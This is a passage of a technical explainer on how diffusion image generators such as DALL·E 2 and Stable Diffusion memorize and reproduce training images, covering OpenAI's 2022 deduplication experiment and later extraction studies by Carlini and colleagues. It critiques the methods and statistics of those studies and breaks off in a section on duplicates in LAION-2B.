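# Removing near-duplicate training images to stop DALL·E 2 copying them: OpenAI's 2022 finding and later tests

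## Why an image generator can copy its training images, and what was known before June 2022

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, is a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. That June, OpenAI's blog post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that earlier internal models had sometimes copied pictures from their training data, and traced the copying to pictures that appeared there in many slightly different versions. The engineers removed the surplus versions, trained a new model and found no more copies. People use image generators to get new pictures, so copying defeats the purpose. It also raises questions of copyright and, when a picture shows a real person, privacy.

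### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model, so its core is a neural network that removes noise from images. Many later systems build on the method set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Training a text-to-image model requires a large collection of captioned images, and OpenAI used hundreds of millions from the internet.

A single training step goes like this. The training program picks an image $x$ at random, along with a random noise level $t$. It then fills a second image $\varepsilon$ with pure static, every pixel an independent draw from a bell curve, and mixes the two:

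$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ runs from 1, where the picture is clean, down to almost 0, where only static remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate $f(x_t, t, c)$ of the static. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate, added up over all pixels:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \varepsilon - f(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

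The program adjusts the network's parameters to make this number slightly smaller, then picks another image and starts again.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 such steps. The user's prompt takes the place of the training caption and steers each step towards images that match it.

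### What repetition does to the loss

The training loss does not reward the network for producing new pictures. It is an average over all the entries in the training set, so if one picture fills $m$ entries, the network's error on that picture counts $m$ times. OpenAI relied on this equivalence elsewhere in the same post. Its filters for violent and sexual images had removed more of some kinds of picture than others, so the engineers gave extra weight to the remaining images of those kinds. They noted that doubling the loss on a picture has the same effect as including it twice.

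To see how far repetition can go, suppose the network could represent any function at all, and that training pushed the loss to its lowest possible value. Estimating the static is the same job as estimating the clean picture, since subtracting one from the mixture leaves the other. It is simplest to write the noisy image as $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise. Many training pictures could have given rise to a particular $y$, the ones close to it more probably than the distant ones. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all these candidates, each weighted by its probability. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive this ideal denoiser for a finite training set. Grouping identical entries, so that picture $x_i$ appears $m_i$ times, turns their formula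 into

$$D(y;\sigma) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, w_i\, x_i}{\sum_i m_i\, w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ measures closeness, and the number of copies multiplies it.

A training set of two one-pixel images shows how duplicates change a denoiser's output. Image A has brightness 0 and image B has brightness 2. The noise strength is 1 and the noisy pixel reads 1.5, which is closer to B. With one copy of each image, B gets 73% of the weight and A gets 27%, so the ideal denoiser outputs 1.46. If the set instead has nine copies of A and one of B, A's share rises to 77% and the output for the same noisy pixel drops to 0.46, which is closer to A.

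Extra copies of A can sway the result only while there is plenty of noise. At a noise strength of 0.25, the same reading of 1.5 favours B by a factor of almost nine million, so nine copies of A make no difference. Repetition therefore matters early in generation, when the static still leaves open which picture will emerge, and the last steps settle on one picture. Over many runs, the ideal denoiser would produce A nine times in ten and B otherwise, and never anything else. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes more generally that the optimal diffusion model always replicates its training data.

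*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) points out that, for an ideal denoiser, a caption only changes the prior weights of the training pictures, much as duplicate copies do. A prompt that repeats a training caption can therefore strongly favour one picture even if the dataset holds few copies of it.

### Why trained networks mostly do not copy

Real diffusion models plainly produce new pictures, although this argument implies that they output only training images, including images that occur once. Most of the research into why came after OpenAI's post. Marion and Wu (2026) survey the explanations in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. A network may have too few parameters to represent the ideal formula for a large dataset. Large parameter updates can keep training from settling into the narrow minimum where that formula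 lies. The network's architecture may favour smoother functions. But Marion and Wu think the main reason in large applications is that training stops before copying begins, and they regard that question as largely resolved.

The evidence on timing comes from Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, who trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps whatever the size of the set. Copying set in later, after roughly 300 steps for every image in the set. With 1,000 faces that means 300,000 steps, with 10,000 faces three million. If the rule extends to hundreds of millions of images, no realistic training run gets anywhere near the point where ordinary images start to come back out. (Bonnaire and colleagues also write that memorization is "not due to data repetition".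 They mean repeated passes over the same dataset, and the remark has no bearing on duplicate images within it.)

However, a model may learn an image with hundreds of copies differently from other images. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network simple enough for proofs. They proved that when the training set mixes duplicated and varied pictures, there is a solution in which the network stores the duplicates outright and captures only general statistics of the rest. The proof doesn't show that training must find this solution, and the network is far smaller than DALL·E 2.

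An experiment by López Amado and colleagues supports this. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and repeated 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each, so that the repeated pictures made up at most a quarter of the training entries. Of 50,000 images generated by the resulting model, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of one of those 64. In a smaller test, they added pictures in 1 to 32 copies to a set of 10,000 and drew 100,000 samples from each of two models. An added picture appeared in the output only if the set contained about eight or more copies of it. The threshold surely depends on the model and on how many samples are drawn, but a trained network can regularly reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data and never output one that appears twice.

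### What counts as a copy

Memorization here means that a model retains a particular training image closely enough that someone could recover the image from the model. OpenAI calls it regurgitation when the model generates a near-copy of a training image. A model can memorize an image without regurgitating it, so a search of its outputs can miss memorized images. López Amado and colleagues also tested for memorization by repeatedly feeding pictures to the denoiser itself at a fixed noise level and checking whether they stayed the same. Of the pictures added to the training set that had never appeared in 100,000 samples, this test flagged between 22% and 88%, depending on where the pictures came from, against a false-alarm rate of 5%. The highest figure was for coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in the rest of the set.

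*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023; usually cited in later work as Carlini et al.) calls a training image extractable if an efficient procedure that is not given the image can get the model to output something within a fixed distance of it. A recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama does not meet this strict standard, because it matches no particular photograph. Researchers also distinguish exact copies, which match a whole training image almost pixel for pixel, from template copies, which match it except in one region that varies.

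All of this requires a way to measure the distance between images, and the obvious ways work badly. For example, one image might show a chessboard from above, filling the frame, and another the same board after a quarter turn. Most people would call these the same picture, but a program that compares files would treat them as different. Comparing pixels works even worse, because the quarter turn swaps every black square for a white one. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible, the root-mean-square pixel distance between the boards is exactly 1. By this measure, each board is closer to a blank grey sheet, at distance 0.5, than to the other board. Nasr and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem in practice, when plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated outputs score as similar.

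The two boards are near-duplicates, images that look almost the same without being identical files, like one clock drawing at different hours. To find such pairs, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image so that similar images get nearby lists. Nasr and colleagues used CLIP, a network that its makers trained to match pictures with captions. It reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels, almost 800,000 colour values, to 512 numbers, and this also makes it affordable to compare millions of images with one another. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

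$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Someone still has to choose a cut-off. Marion and Wu, for example, count an output as a copy when its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 in the embedding of a network built for copy detection. Change the network or the cut-off and the number of copies changes too, and so does the number of duplicates that deduplication (removing all but one image from each group of duplicates or near-duplicates before training) will take out.

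### The precedent in language models

By early 2022 researchers had already connected duplication with copying in text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, a 2021 paper by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, examined several datasets used to train language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. One was C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed duplicates, yet a 61-word passage about wedding design still occurred in it more than 60,000 times. There were also near-duplicates, such as two airline advertisements that differed only in the cities, the months and the number of weekly flights. Exact matching of whole documents misses such pairs.

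Lee and colleagues built one tool that removes documents that overlap heavily with another document, and a second that cuts out any passage of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs elsewhere. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original data and one on each cleaned version. They then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt, and counted the tokens in runs of 50 or more copied word for word from the training data.

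| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying about tenfold without making the models worse at predicting unseen text. Some copying remained, and when Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the opening of a training text, even those trained on deduplicated data reproduced the continuation more often if the text had duplicates in the original set. They suggested that removing the tendency entirely might require stricter deduplication.

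Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, then measured how copying grows with repetition. A model that had memorized its data perfectly would output a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one, as the ideal denoiser does with images. The language models they tested output the ten-copy passage about 1,000 times as often, and hardly ever reproduced passages that occurred once. Most of the copying therefore comes from a minority of heavily repeated passages, so removing their extra copies should reduce copying far more than it would if copying were proportional to repetition.

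Their direct test supported this. From a million generated texts, they recovered 1,427,212 distinct training passages of 400 characters from the model trained on ordinary C4, and 68,090 from the model trained on the deduplicated version, about twenty times fewer. However, Lee and colleagues had trained both models, so the tenfold and twentyfold reductions are different measurements of the same models, not independent experiments. Kandpal and colleagues also studied only exact duplicates, and described near-duplicates as a challenging open problem. They noted that image datasets contained duplicates too, but that it was still unclear whether duplication was the main reason attacks could recover training data from models outside language.

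## What OpenAI measured, removed and found in June 2022

OpenAI published its post on June 28, 2022. The reference list of OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists Alex Nichol, one of the researchers behind DALL·E 2, as the author. The first two of the post's three parts cover violent and sexual training images and the biases that came from filtering them out, and the last covers copying. OpenAI had been working on copying since at least April. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), published that month, mentions in an appendix that the production version of DALL·E 2 included changes for "preventing unwanted memorization", but gives no details. The June post presumably describes at least some of those changes.

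OpenAI wanted to stop the copying for the sake of originality, copyright and privacy.

### The search for copies

To find copies, the engineers had a trained model generate an image for each of 50,000 captions from the training set. A program ranked the outputs by how similar each looked to the training image for its caption. People then inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. OpenAI still felt it necessary to bring the rate down to zero.

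Because the program sorted the pairs of pictures first, nobody had to look at all 50,000, and the inspection by hand removed false alarms such as two unrelated images with the same grey background. But nobody would have seen a copy that the program ranked low. The program also compared each output with only one training image, so it could miss a copy of a different one. The few hundred copies found are therefore a minimum for these 50,000 outputs. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because hardly anyone types a training caption word for word, and other prompts presumably produce copies less often.

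### What the copied images had in common

Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, drawings made of plain shapes and flat colours. Nichol thought they were easy to memorize because they contain so little information. More importantly, they all had many near-duplicates in the training set. In Nichol's example, the set might contain drawings of the same clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. These drawings differ only in the hands, so during training they act almost like repeated copies of the clock face. A search for each copied image's nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to it, confirmed that every one had near-duplicates.

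Deduplication later removed almost a quarter of the dataset, which shows that most images had no near-duplicates. If the duplicates all came in pairs and deduplication removed one image from each, almost half of the images had a near-duplicate. With larger groups, the share would be smaller, down to about a quarter. So if duplicates had nothing to do with copying, at least half of the few hundred copied images should have had no near-duplicates.

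The same figures show that one near-duplicate is usually not enough to cause copying. If the 50,000 captions were a fair sample, about 12,000 to 25,000 of them belonged to images with at least one near-duplicate, yet only a few hundred led to copies. This fits López Amado and colleagues' finding that pictures began to reappear only above a certain number of copies.

The features that the copied images shared could not show whether duplication caused the copying. Simple graphics may well be easy to memorize and also unusually common among near-duplicates, so duplication could be correlated with copying without causing it. To test this, OpenAI had to remove the duplicates and train again.

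### Finding duplicates among hundreds of millions of images

The plan was to have a neural network find groups of images that looked similar, and to keep one image from each group. The obvious method compares every image with every other. For $N$ images that takes

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \approx \frac{N^2}{2}$$

comparisons. OpenAI did not give the exact size of its dataset, but for 400 million images the number is 80 quadrillion. Nichol put the real figure at hundreds of quadrillions and considered it technically within reach, but OpenAI found a method that did almost as well for a small fraction of the cost. It relies on clustering, which splits the dataset into groups of images whose embeddings lie close together:

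1. Compute an embedding for every image.
2. Divide the images into $K$ clusters. OpenAI's test used 1,024.
3. Compare each image only with the others in its cluster, and note which pairs are similar enough to count as duplicates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different cluster boundaries, and pool the pairs found.
5. Keep one image from each group of duplicates and delete the rest.

If the clusters are equally large, each contains $N/K$ images, and the total number of comparisons for one clustering is

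$$K \cdot \frac{(N/K)^2}{2} = \frac{N^2}{2K}.$$

With 1,024 equal clusters, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 1,024. Real clusters vary in size, which makes the saving smaller. If one cluster held a tenth of the 400 million images, it alone would require about 800 trillion comparisons, ten times the total for equal clusters.

This shortcut can miss duplicates that fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. If an embedding were a single number, for example, one clock might be at 4.9 and its near-duplicate at 5.1. A boundary at 5.0 would put them in different clusters, and the program would never compare them. On a small subset of the data, a search using one clustering found 85% of all duplicate pairs.

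OpenAI raised that share by clustering several times, because its engineers had noticed that clustering a different random subset of the data often produces quite different boundaries. If the next boundary falls at 5.4, both clocks land in the same cluster and the program finds the pair. OpenAI settled on five clusterings, and the program looked for each image's duplicates in all five clusters that contained it.

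| Method | Comparisons for 400 million images, with equal clusters | Duplicate pairs found in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 80 quadrillion | 100% by definition |
| One clustering, $K = 1{,}024$ | 78 trillion | 85% |
| Five clusterings | at most 390 trillion | 97% |

Five clusterings still need about 200 times fewer comparisons than checking every pair.

### What the missing 3% means

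If each clustering missed a random 15% of pairs, independently of the others, all five would miss the same pair with probability $0.15^5$, or about 0.008%. The method missed 3%, roughly 400 times as many, so some pairs must be consistently hard to find. For instance, if 22.5% of pairs had a two-in-three chance of being split by each clustering and the rest were never split, one clustering would find 85% of pairs and five would find 97%, as OpenAI measured. The hard pairs are probably the looser matches, such as two versions of a drawing that differ in several ways. Their embeddings lie further apart, so a cluster boundary is more likely to pass between them.

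However, the share of pairs found understates how well the program prevents copying. For example, a cluster boundary might split 100 near-identical images of a clock into groups of 90 and 10. The program would miss the 900 pairs that cross the boundary, or 18% of the 4,950 pairs in total. But it keeps only one image from each cluster, so it would still remove 98 of the 100. Two remaining copies are much less of a problem than 100 if a model mainly copies images that are repeated many times in its training data.

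Results from language models give some reason for caution. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reported that deduplication reduced the memorization of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but did not help with passages repeated more often. The paper suggests this is because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect, and because equally valid definitions of a duplicate identify different passages.

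The same limit applies to OpenAI's 97%, which shows how well the shortcut reproduced a full comparison using the same similarity measure, not whether that measure recognised every pair a person would call duplicates. OpenAI did not name the network or publish the cut-off.

### Training on the smaller dataset

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, which OpenAI had not expected. The company's filters for violent and sexual images had removed only about 5%, even though it had deliberately set them to remove too much rather than too little. Many of the duplicate pairs also differed in meaningful ways. The clock drawings, for example, might make a model memorize one clock face, but they might also teach it what different times look like. The engineers therefore worried that deduplication had made the model worse.

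OpenAI trained two models with identical hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. Human raters then compared the results using the same evaluations as for GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator. In the procedure Ramesh and colleagues describe, raters see two images and choose the more realistic one or, when also shown a caption, the one that fits it better. They can also answer that they are not sure.

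The raters slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data. OpenAI took this as a sign that the redundant images had been hurting performance, which is plausible, since training on more versions of the same clock leaves fewer steps for new images. But Nichol gave no percentages. The margin of error in Ramesh and colleagues' comparisons was about three percentage points, and with a similar margin, a preference of 52% to 48% could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that deduplication did no visible harm to overall quality. Such ratings would probably not reveal whether the model had become worse at drawing a clock at a requested time.

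OpenAI then repeated the search for copies with the model trained on deduplicated data. Given the captions of 50,000 training images, the model never reproduced the matching image. The engineers also compared each output with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a different image, and found no copies.

### How strong the evidence is

The fall from a few hundred copies to none cannot be luck. If the true rate had stayed at, say, 300 in 50,000, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in $10^{130}$. The smaller dataset is also an unlikely explanation, because deleting a random quarter of the images would have left about 15 clocks in a group of 20.

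The experiment also helps to separate the effect of duplication from that of simplicity. Deduplication left at least one image from every group in the dataset, so plenty of simple graphics remained. If simplicity alone caused copying, the model trained on the deduplicated data should have reproduced some of them. If both models trained for the same number of steps, this model also saw each remaining image up to a third more often than the first did, which should have encouraged copying, if anything.

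Two gaps in the account somewhat weaken the comparison. Nichol reported no count of copies for the natural control, the model OpenAI trained on the full dataset with identical hyperparameters. He also wrote only that the original few hundred copies came from "a trained model". If this was an older model, it may have differed in other ways that affect copying, such as how long it trained.

The other gap is that Nichol did not say which captions the second search used. Deleting an image from a captioned dataset normally deletes its caption too, so if OpenAI reused the original 50,000 captions, almost a quarter of them were no longer in the training data. The share must have been far higher among the few hundred that had led to copies, since a group of 20 clocks keeps only one of its 20 captions. In those cases, the new model would have been tested mostly on unfamiliar prompts. A harder test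 would have used the captions of the images that survived from those groups. The comparison with the whole training set partly makes up for this, because it would have caught the surviving clock if any of the old clock captions had produced it.

Finding no copies in 50,000 outputs does not rule out a small rate of copying. If each output has a probability $p$ of being a copy, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%, so the true rate is below that with 95% confidence. That is at least a hundredfold reduction from 300 in 50,000, compared with the roughly tenfold reduction that Lee and colleagues had measured in text. But in a dataset of 400 million captions, a rate of 0.006% would mean that 24,000 captions still produced a copy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that early users had made more than three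 million images by May 18, 2022. At the same rate, about 180 of these would be copies, although the true number should be lower if users' prompts rarely match training captions.

The limit of 0.006% is also an average over prompts, and OpenAI apparently generated only one image for each. Suppose 250 of the captions still had a 1% chance each of producing a copy every time they were used. With one image per caption, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no copies from any of them. With 500 images per caption, each of the 250 would have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one copy. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes a later test that used 500 images per prompt, with prompts taken from the most heavily duplicated training examples.

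More draws would not help if the search program cannot recognise copies. If a network gives very different embeddings to fifty crops of one photograph, deduplication with that network keeps all fifty. A model trained on them might learn the photograph and produce a fifty-first crop, and a search using the same network would miss the copy. Checking the top matches by hand would not help, because the altered copy would not be among them. The search would still find an exact copy of any of the fifty. OpenAI did not say whether it used the same network for deduplication and for the search.

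It is also unclear how directly the result applies to the DALL·E 2 that people used. OpenAI had seen the copying in "internal predecessors", and did not say whether the model that passed the second search was the one it released. Ramesh and colleagues write that the production version had a modified architecture and was trained for longer on a larger dataset than the models in their paper. Longer training can increase copying, and more data can reduce it. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment to find out, because OpenAI has published neither the training images nor the models.

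OpenAI called deduplication "a good first step towards preventing memorization" but wrote that deduplication does not fully explain why or how models like DALL·E 2 memorize their training data. Carlini and colleagues could train their own models on public images. They tested deduplication in 2023 and called it "not a perfect solution" in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

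## Carlini et al. (2023): extraction from other models and a direct test of deduplication

Carlini et al. (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on 160 million images; Imagen, a larger generator that Google had not released; and small models that they trained on CIFAR-10. They did not test DALL·E 2, so their results can't show whether deduplication worked for OpenAI's model, but they do bear on OpenAI's explanation that duplicates cause copying.

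### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to find the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, because language models had proved far more likely to memorize repeated data. They generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in total. To save time, they used fewer and larger denoising steps, which made the images slightly worse.

The program searched for copies by comparing the model's outputs with each other, without using the training images. Two runs from different random noise normally give different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 outputs for a caption were nearly identical, the program flagged them as a probable copy. To avoid false matches between plain backgrounds, it cut each image into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two images by the pair of tiles that differed most.

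Only then did the researchers compare the flagged outputs with the training images. An output counted as a copy if its root-mean-square pixel distance from the original was at most 0.15:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2} \le 0.15$$

Here $d$ is the number of colour values in an image, and each value runs from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by a distance of about 0.02. The generated portrait of Barack Obama that did not count as a copy was more than 0.3 from the closest training photographs. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion generated an image at a distance of 0.031 from a training photograph of her.

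### What came out of Stable Diffusion

Using the distance rule, the researchers identified 94 copied images. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and found 13 more, for a total of 107. The January 2023 preprint mistakenly gives the total as 109. The version published that August corrects it, but court filings have repeated the old number.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This supports OpenAI's explanation less than it seems to, because the search tried only heavily duplicated images. An image that occurred once could not have appeared in the results, even if the model had memorized it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A fair test would compare the share of images copied at each level of duplication, which requires knowing how many of the 350,000 candidates were at each level. The paper doesn't give those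 counts.

The search shows that a model can reproduce an image whose copies make up only about one in a million training images. It also shows that having many duplicates is not enough for an image to be reproduced, since more than 99.9% of the candidates yielded no detected copy.

The copied images looked quite different from the ones OpenAI had found, which were almost all simple vector graphics. Of the images from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. So a model can copy pictures that aren't simple, although simplicity does seem to make copying more likely. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, trained an existing generator further on 10,000 web images without duplicates. Its outputs tended to match training images more closely when those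 images were simple, with a correlation of about 0.3.

### Comparing the rates

Carlini and colleagues recovered a training image for 107 of 350,000 captions, or 0.03%. If OpenAI's "few hundred" copies from 50,000 captions were 300, its rate was 0.6%, about twenty times higher. The difference is surprising because Carlini and colleagues chose the most promising captions and generated 500 images for each, while OpenAI apparently generated one.

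However, the two searches counted copies differently. The program flagged a caption only if 500 attempts yielded at least ten copies, so a caption that produced a copy 1% of the time had only a 3% chance of being flagged. OpenAI's inspectors could accept a single copy, and they had no fixed pixel distance to apply. The models and datasets also differed, so the figures can't be used to compare how much the models copied.

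One legal filing about AI and copyright greatly understated the rate by arguing that only 109 of 175 million generated images were duplicates or near-duplicates of training images. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, calls the 175 million "just wrong" as the denominator and gives 350,000 as the correct number. The 500 outputs for each caption were repeated attempts to recover the same training image, and the 109 is a count of training images, not outputs. Since the program flagged a caption only after at least ten nearly identical outputs, the 175 million images probably included more than 1,000 copies.

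Carlini thinks even the rate per caption may be misleading. The team wanted to prove that models can leak private images, such as photographs of faces, and a search for copied art might have found much more. The strict distance rule also misses many copies that a person would recognise, so the count is a lower bound on what the model had memorized. The count also does not estimate how often ordinary users see copies, because the researchers chose prompts to provoke copying. Carlini advises lawyers to conclude only that models sometimes output training images.

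### Copies of images that occur only once

For Imagen, Nasr and colleagues tried only the 1,000 most duplicated images, again with 500 outputs each, and recovered 23. They describe this as a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the 1,000 most duplicated images should give a higher rate than the 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion, which included much less duplicated ones. If all 107 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own 1,000 most duplicated images, its rate for those images would be 10.7%, compared with Imagen's 2.3%.

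Another search tested whether a model could copy an image that had no duplicates in its training data. The researchers suspected that models were more likely to reproduce unusual images than typical ones, so they ranked the training images by their average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. Imagen reproduced three of its 500 most isolated images, none of which had a duplicate in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most isolated images.

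Three images are enough to show that duplication isn't the only cause of copying. They don't conflict with what OpenAI observed, because its search would almost certainly have missed copying of this kind. The DALL·E 2 model that Ramesh and colleagues describe was trained on about 250 million images. A random sample of 50,000 captions from such a dataset would include, on average, 0.1 of the 500 most isolated images.

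It is less clear why Imagen copied these images and Stable Diffusion did not. Nasr and colleagues point to Imagen's larger network, its longer training and its smaller dataset. The last reason is hard to accept, because Imagen was trained on about 860 million image-text pairs, according to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced it. That is more than five times the 160 million that Nasr and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion.

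Unusual images may also have been the wrong ones to search. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained small diffusion models on artificial strings of symbols, no two of them the same, and recorded when each string first appeared in the output. Strings made of common parts appeared first. In a model trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, faces with common features also appeared before rare ones. If Imagen does the same, it may have memorized many ordinary images that occur only once, and nobody has searched for those. But the face model was trained until 29% of its outputs were copies, whereas Imagen saw each training pair only about six times.

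Nasr and colleagues also added random noise images to a training set, inserting each between 1 and 64 times. They scored each image by how much lower the model's loss was on it than on similar noise images that were not in the training set. Some of the added images reached the maximum score after only two insertions. This is weaker evidence than the three Imagen pictures, because a high score shows that training left a trace of the image in the model, but not that anyone could extract the image.

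### Retraining without duplicates

The experiment closest to a repeat of OpenAI's used CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models without captions, each on a random half of the 50,000 photographs, and generated 65,536 images from each, about a million altogether. A fixed cutoff for pixel distance did not work, because nearly all the matches closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers instead counted an output as a copy when it was unusually close to one training image, in effect when its distance from that image was less than half its average distance from the 50 nearest. By this rule, the models had copied 1,280 different training images.

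The researchers then used a program called imagededup to find and remove 5,275 images whose similarity to another image scored above 0.85. After retraining the model, they generated another million images and found 986 copied training images, 23% fewer than before.

The 986 copied images probably came from a new set of 16 models, although the paper attributes them to a single "model". The paper also uses "a diffusion model" in a caption about the original 16. And when Nasr and colleagues tested two published diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, they found only 232 and 301 copied images in a million outputs from each. If the 986 did come from one model, the comparison would be unfair, because 16 models trained on different halves of the data can copy a wider range of images than one can.

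### Why copying fell by 23% in one test and to zero in the other

Carlini et al. searched much harder than OpenAI. They generated 21 images for every image in CIFAR-10, while OpenAI generated one for every several thousand in its dataset. This difference can't fully explain why Carlini et al. found copies and OpenAI didn't. They found copies of 986 different images in about a million outputs, so at least 0.094% of the outputs were copies. At that rate, OpenAI's 50,000 outputs would have included about 47.

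Leftover duplicates may account for some of the remaining copies. Imagededup removed about a tenth of CIFAR-10, while OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its data, but the two datasets may have contained different proportions of duplicates. However, when the researchers tested the two published models, they counted only images without duplicates and still found hundreds of copies.

The rule for counting copies may also make deduplication look less effective than it was. Suppose an output is 0.05 from a training picture that appears 40 times, and 0.2 from each of the next ten images. Its average distance from the 50 nearest images is 0.08, and because 0.05 is more than half of that, the output doesn't count as a copy. If CIFAR-10 contains groups of duplicates this large, the original count of 1,280 is too low and deduplication reduced copying by more than 23%.

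Captions should have made copying more likely in OpenAI's test than in the CIFAR-10 models, which had no captions. Somepalli and colleagues found that a model copied least when all its training images shared one caption and most when each image had its own descriptive caption, which they compare to a key that retrieves a particular image from the model. OpenAI prompted its model with the exact captions of training images and still found no copies.

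In the same experiments, the effect of duplicates depended on their captions. Somepalli and colleagues scored each model by the 95th percentile of its outputs' similarity to training images. Without duplicates, the score was 0.638. When some images appeared in training five times as often as the others, always with the same caption, it rose to 0.663. When the repeated images had varied captions, it fell to 0.576.

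The most convincing explanation for the different results is the amount of training per image. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's code for this experiment. OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model processed 64 million images in training, or 1,280 passes over the dataset, while the DALL·E 2 model that Ramesh and colleagues describe made about 6.6 passes over its 250 million images. A CIFAR-10 photograph that occurs once is therefore used in training as often as a picture with almost 200 copies in DALL·E 2's data, and removing duplicates does nothing to stop a model from memorizing that photograph.

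Comparing the number of passes over the training data probably understates the difference. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger datasets even when the models had seen every image equally often. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that the start of copying depends on the number of parameter updates, not on how often each image is repeated. OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model was trained with ten updates per training image, and DALL·E 2 with about 0.003. DALL·E 2's network size has the opposite effect, since Bonnaire and colleagues also found that wider networks start copying sooner, but copying would have to start thousands of times sooner to close the gap.

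Carlini and colleagues expect deduplication to be "much more effective" for models trained on larger datasets. They base this on the stronger link between duplication and copying in Stable Diffusion, but their choice of prompts exaggerated that link. A better reason is that models trained on larger datasets typically train on each image fewer times. Testing the prediction requires a large model that was trained on deduplicated data and is open to outside examination, such as Stable Diffusion 2.

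## Copying in models trained on deduplicated data, 2023 to 2026

Stable Diffusion's training images come from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web. Outsiders can search that collection, so they can also check OpenAI's side findings that almost a quarter of its own training images were redundant and that deleting them did not visibly harm the model.

### How many web images are duplicates

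Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, found up to 682 million duplicates, about a third of the collection. They compressed the CLIP embeddings so heavily that the search took only days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The compression made the search somewhat less accurate. In a sample they checked with the uncompressed embeddings, about 91% of the flagged images still counted as near-duplicates. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, adds that about 500 million of the duplicates are identical files, which are much easier to find than the near-duplicate clock images OpenAI found. The share of duplicates that surprised OpenAI's engineers seems to be normal for images from the web.

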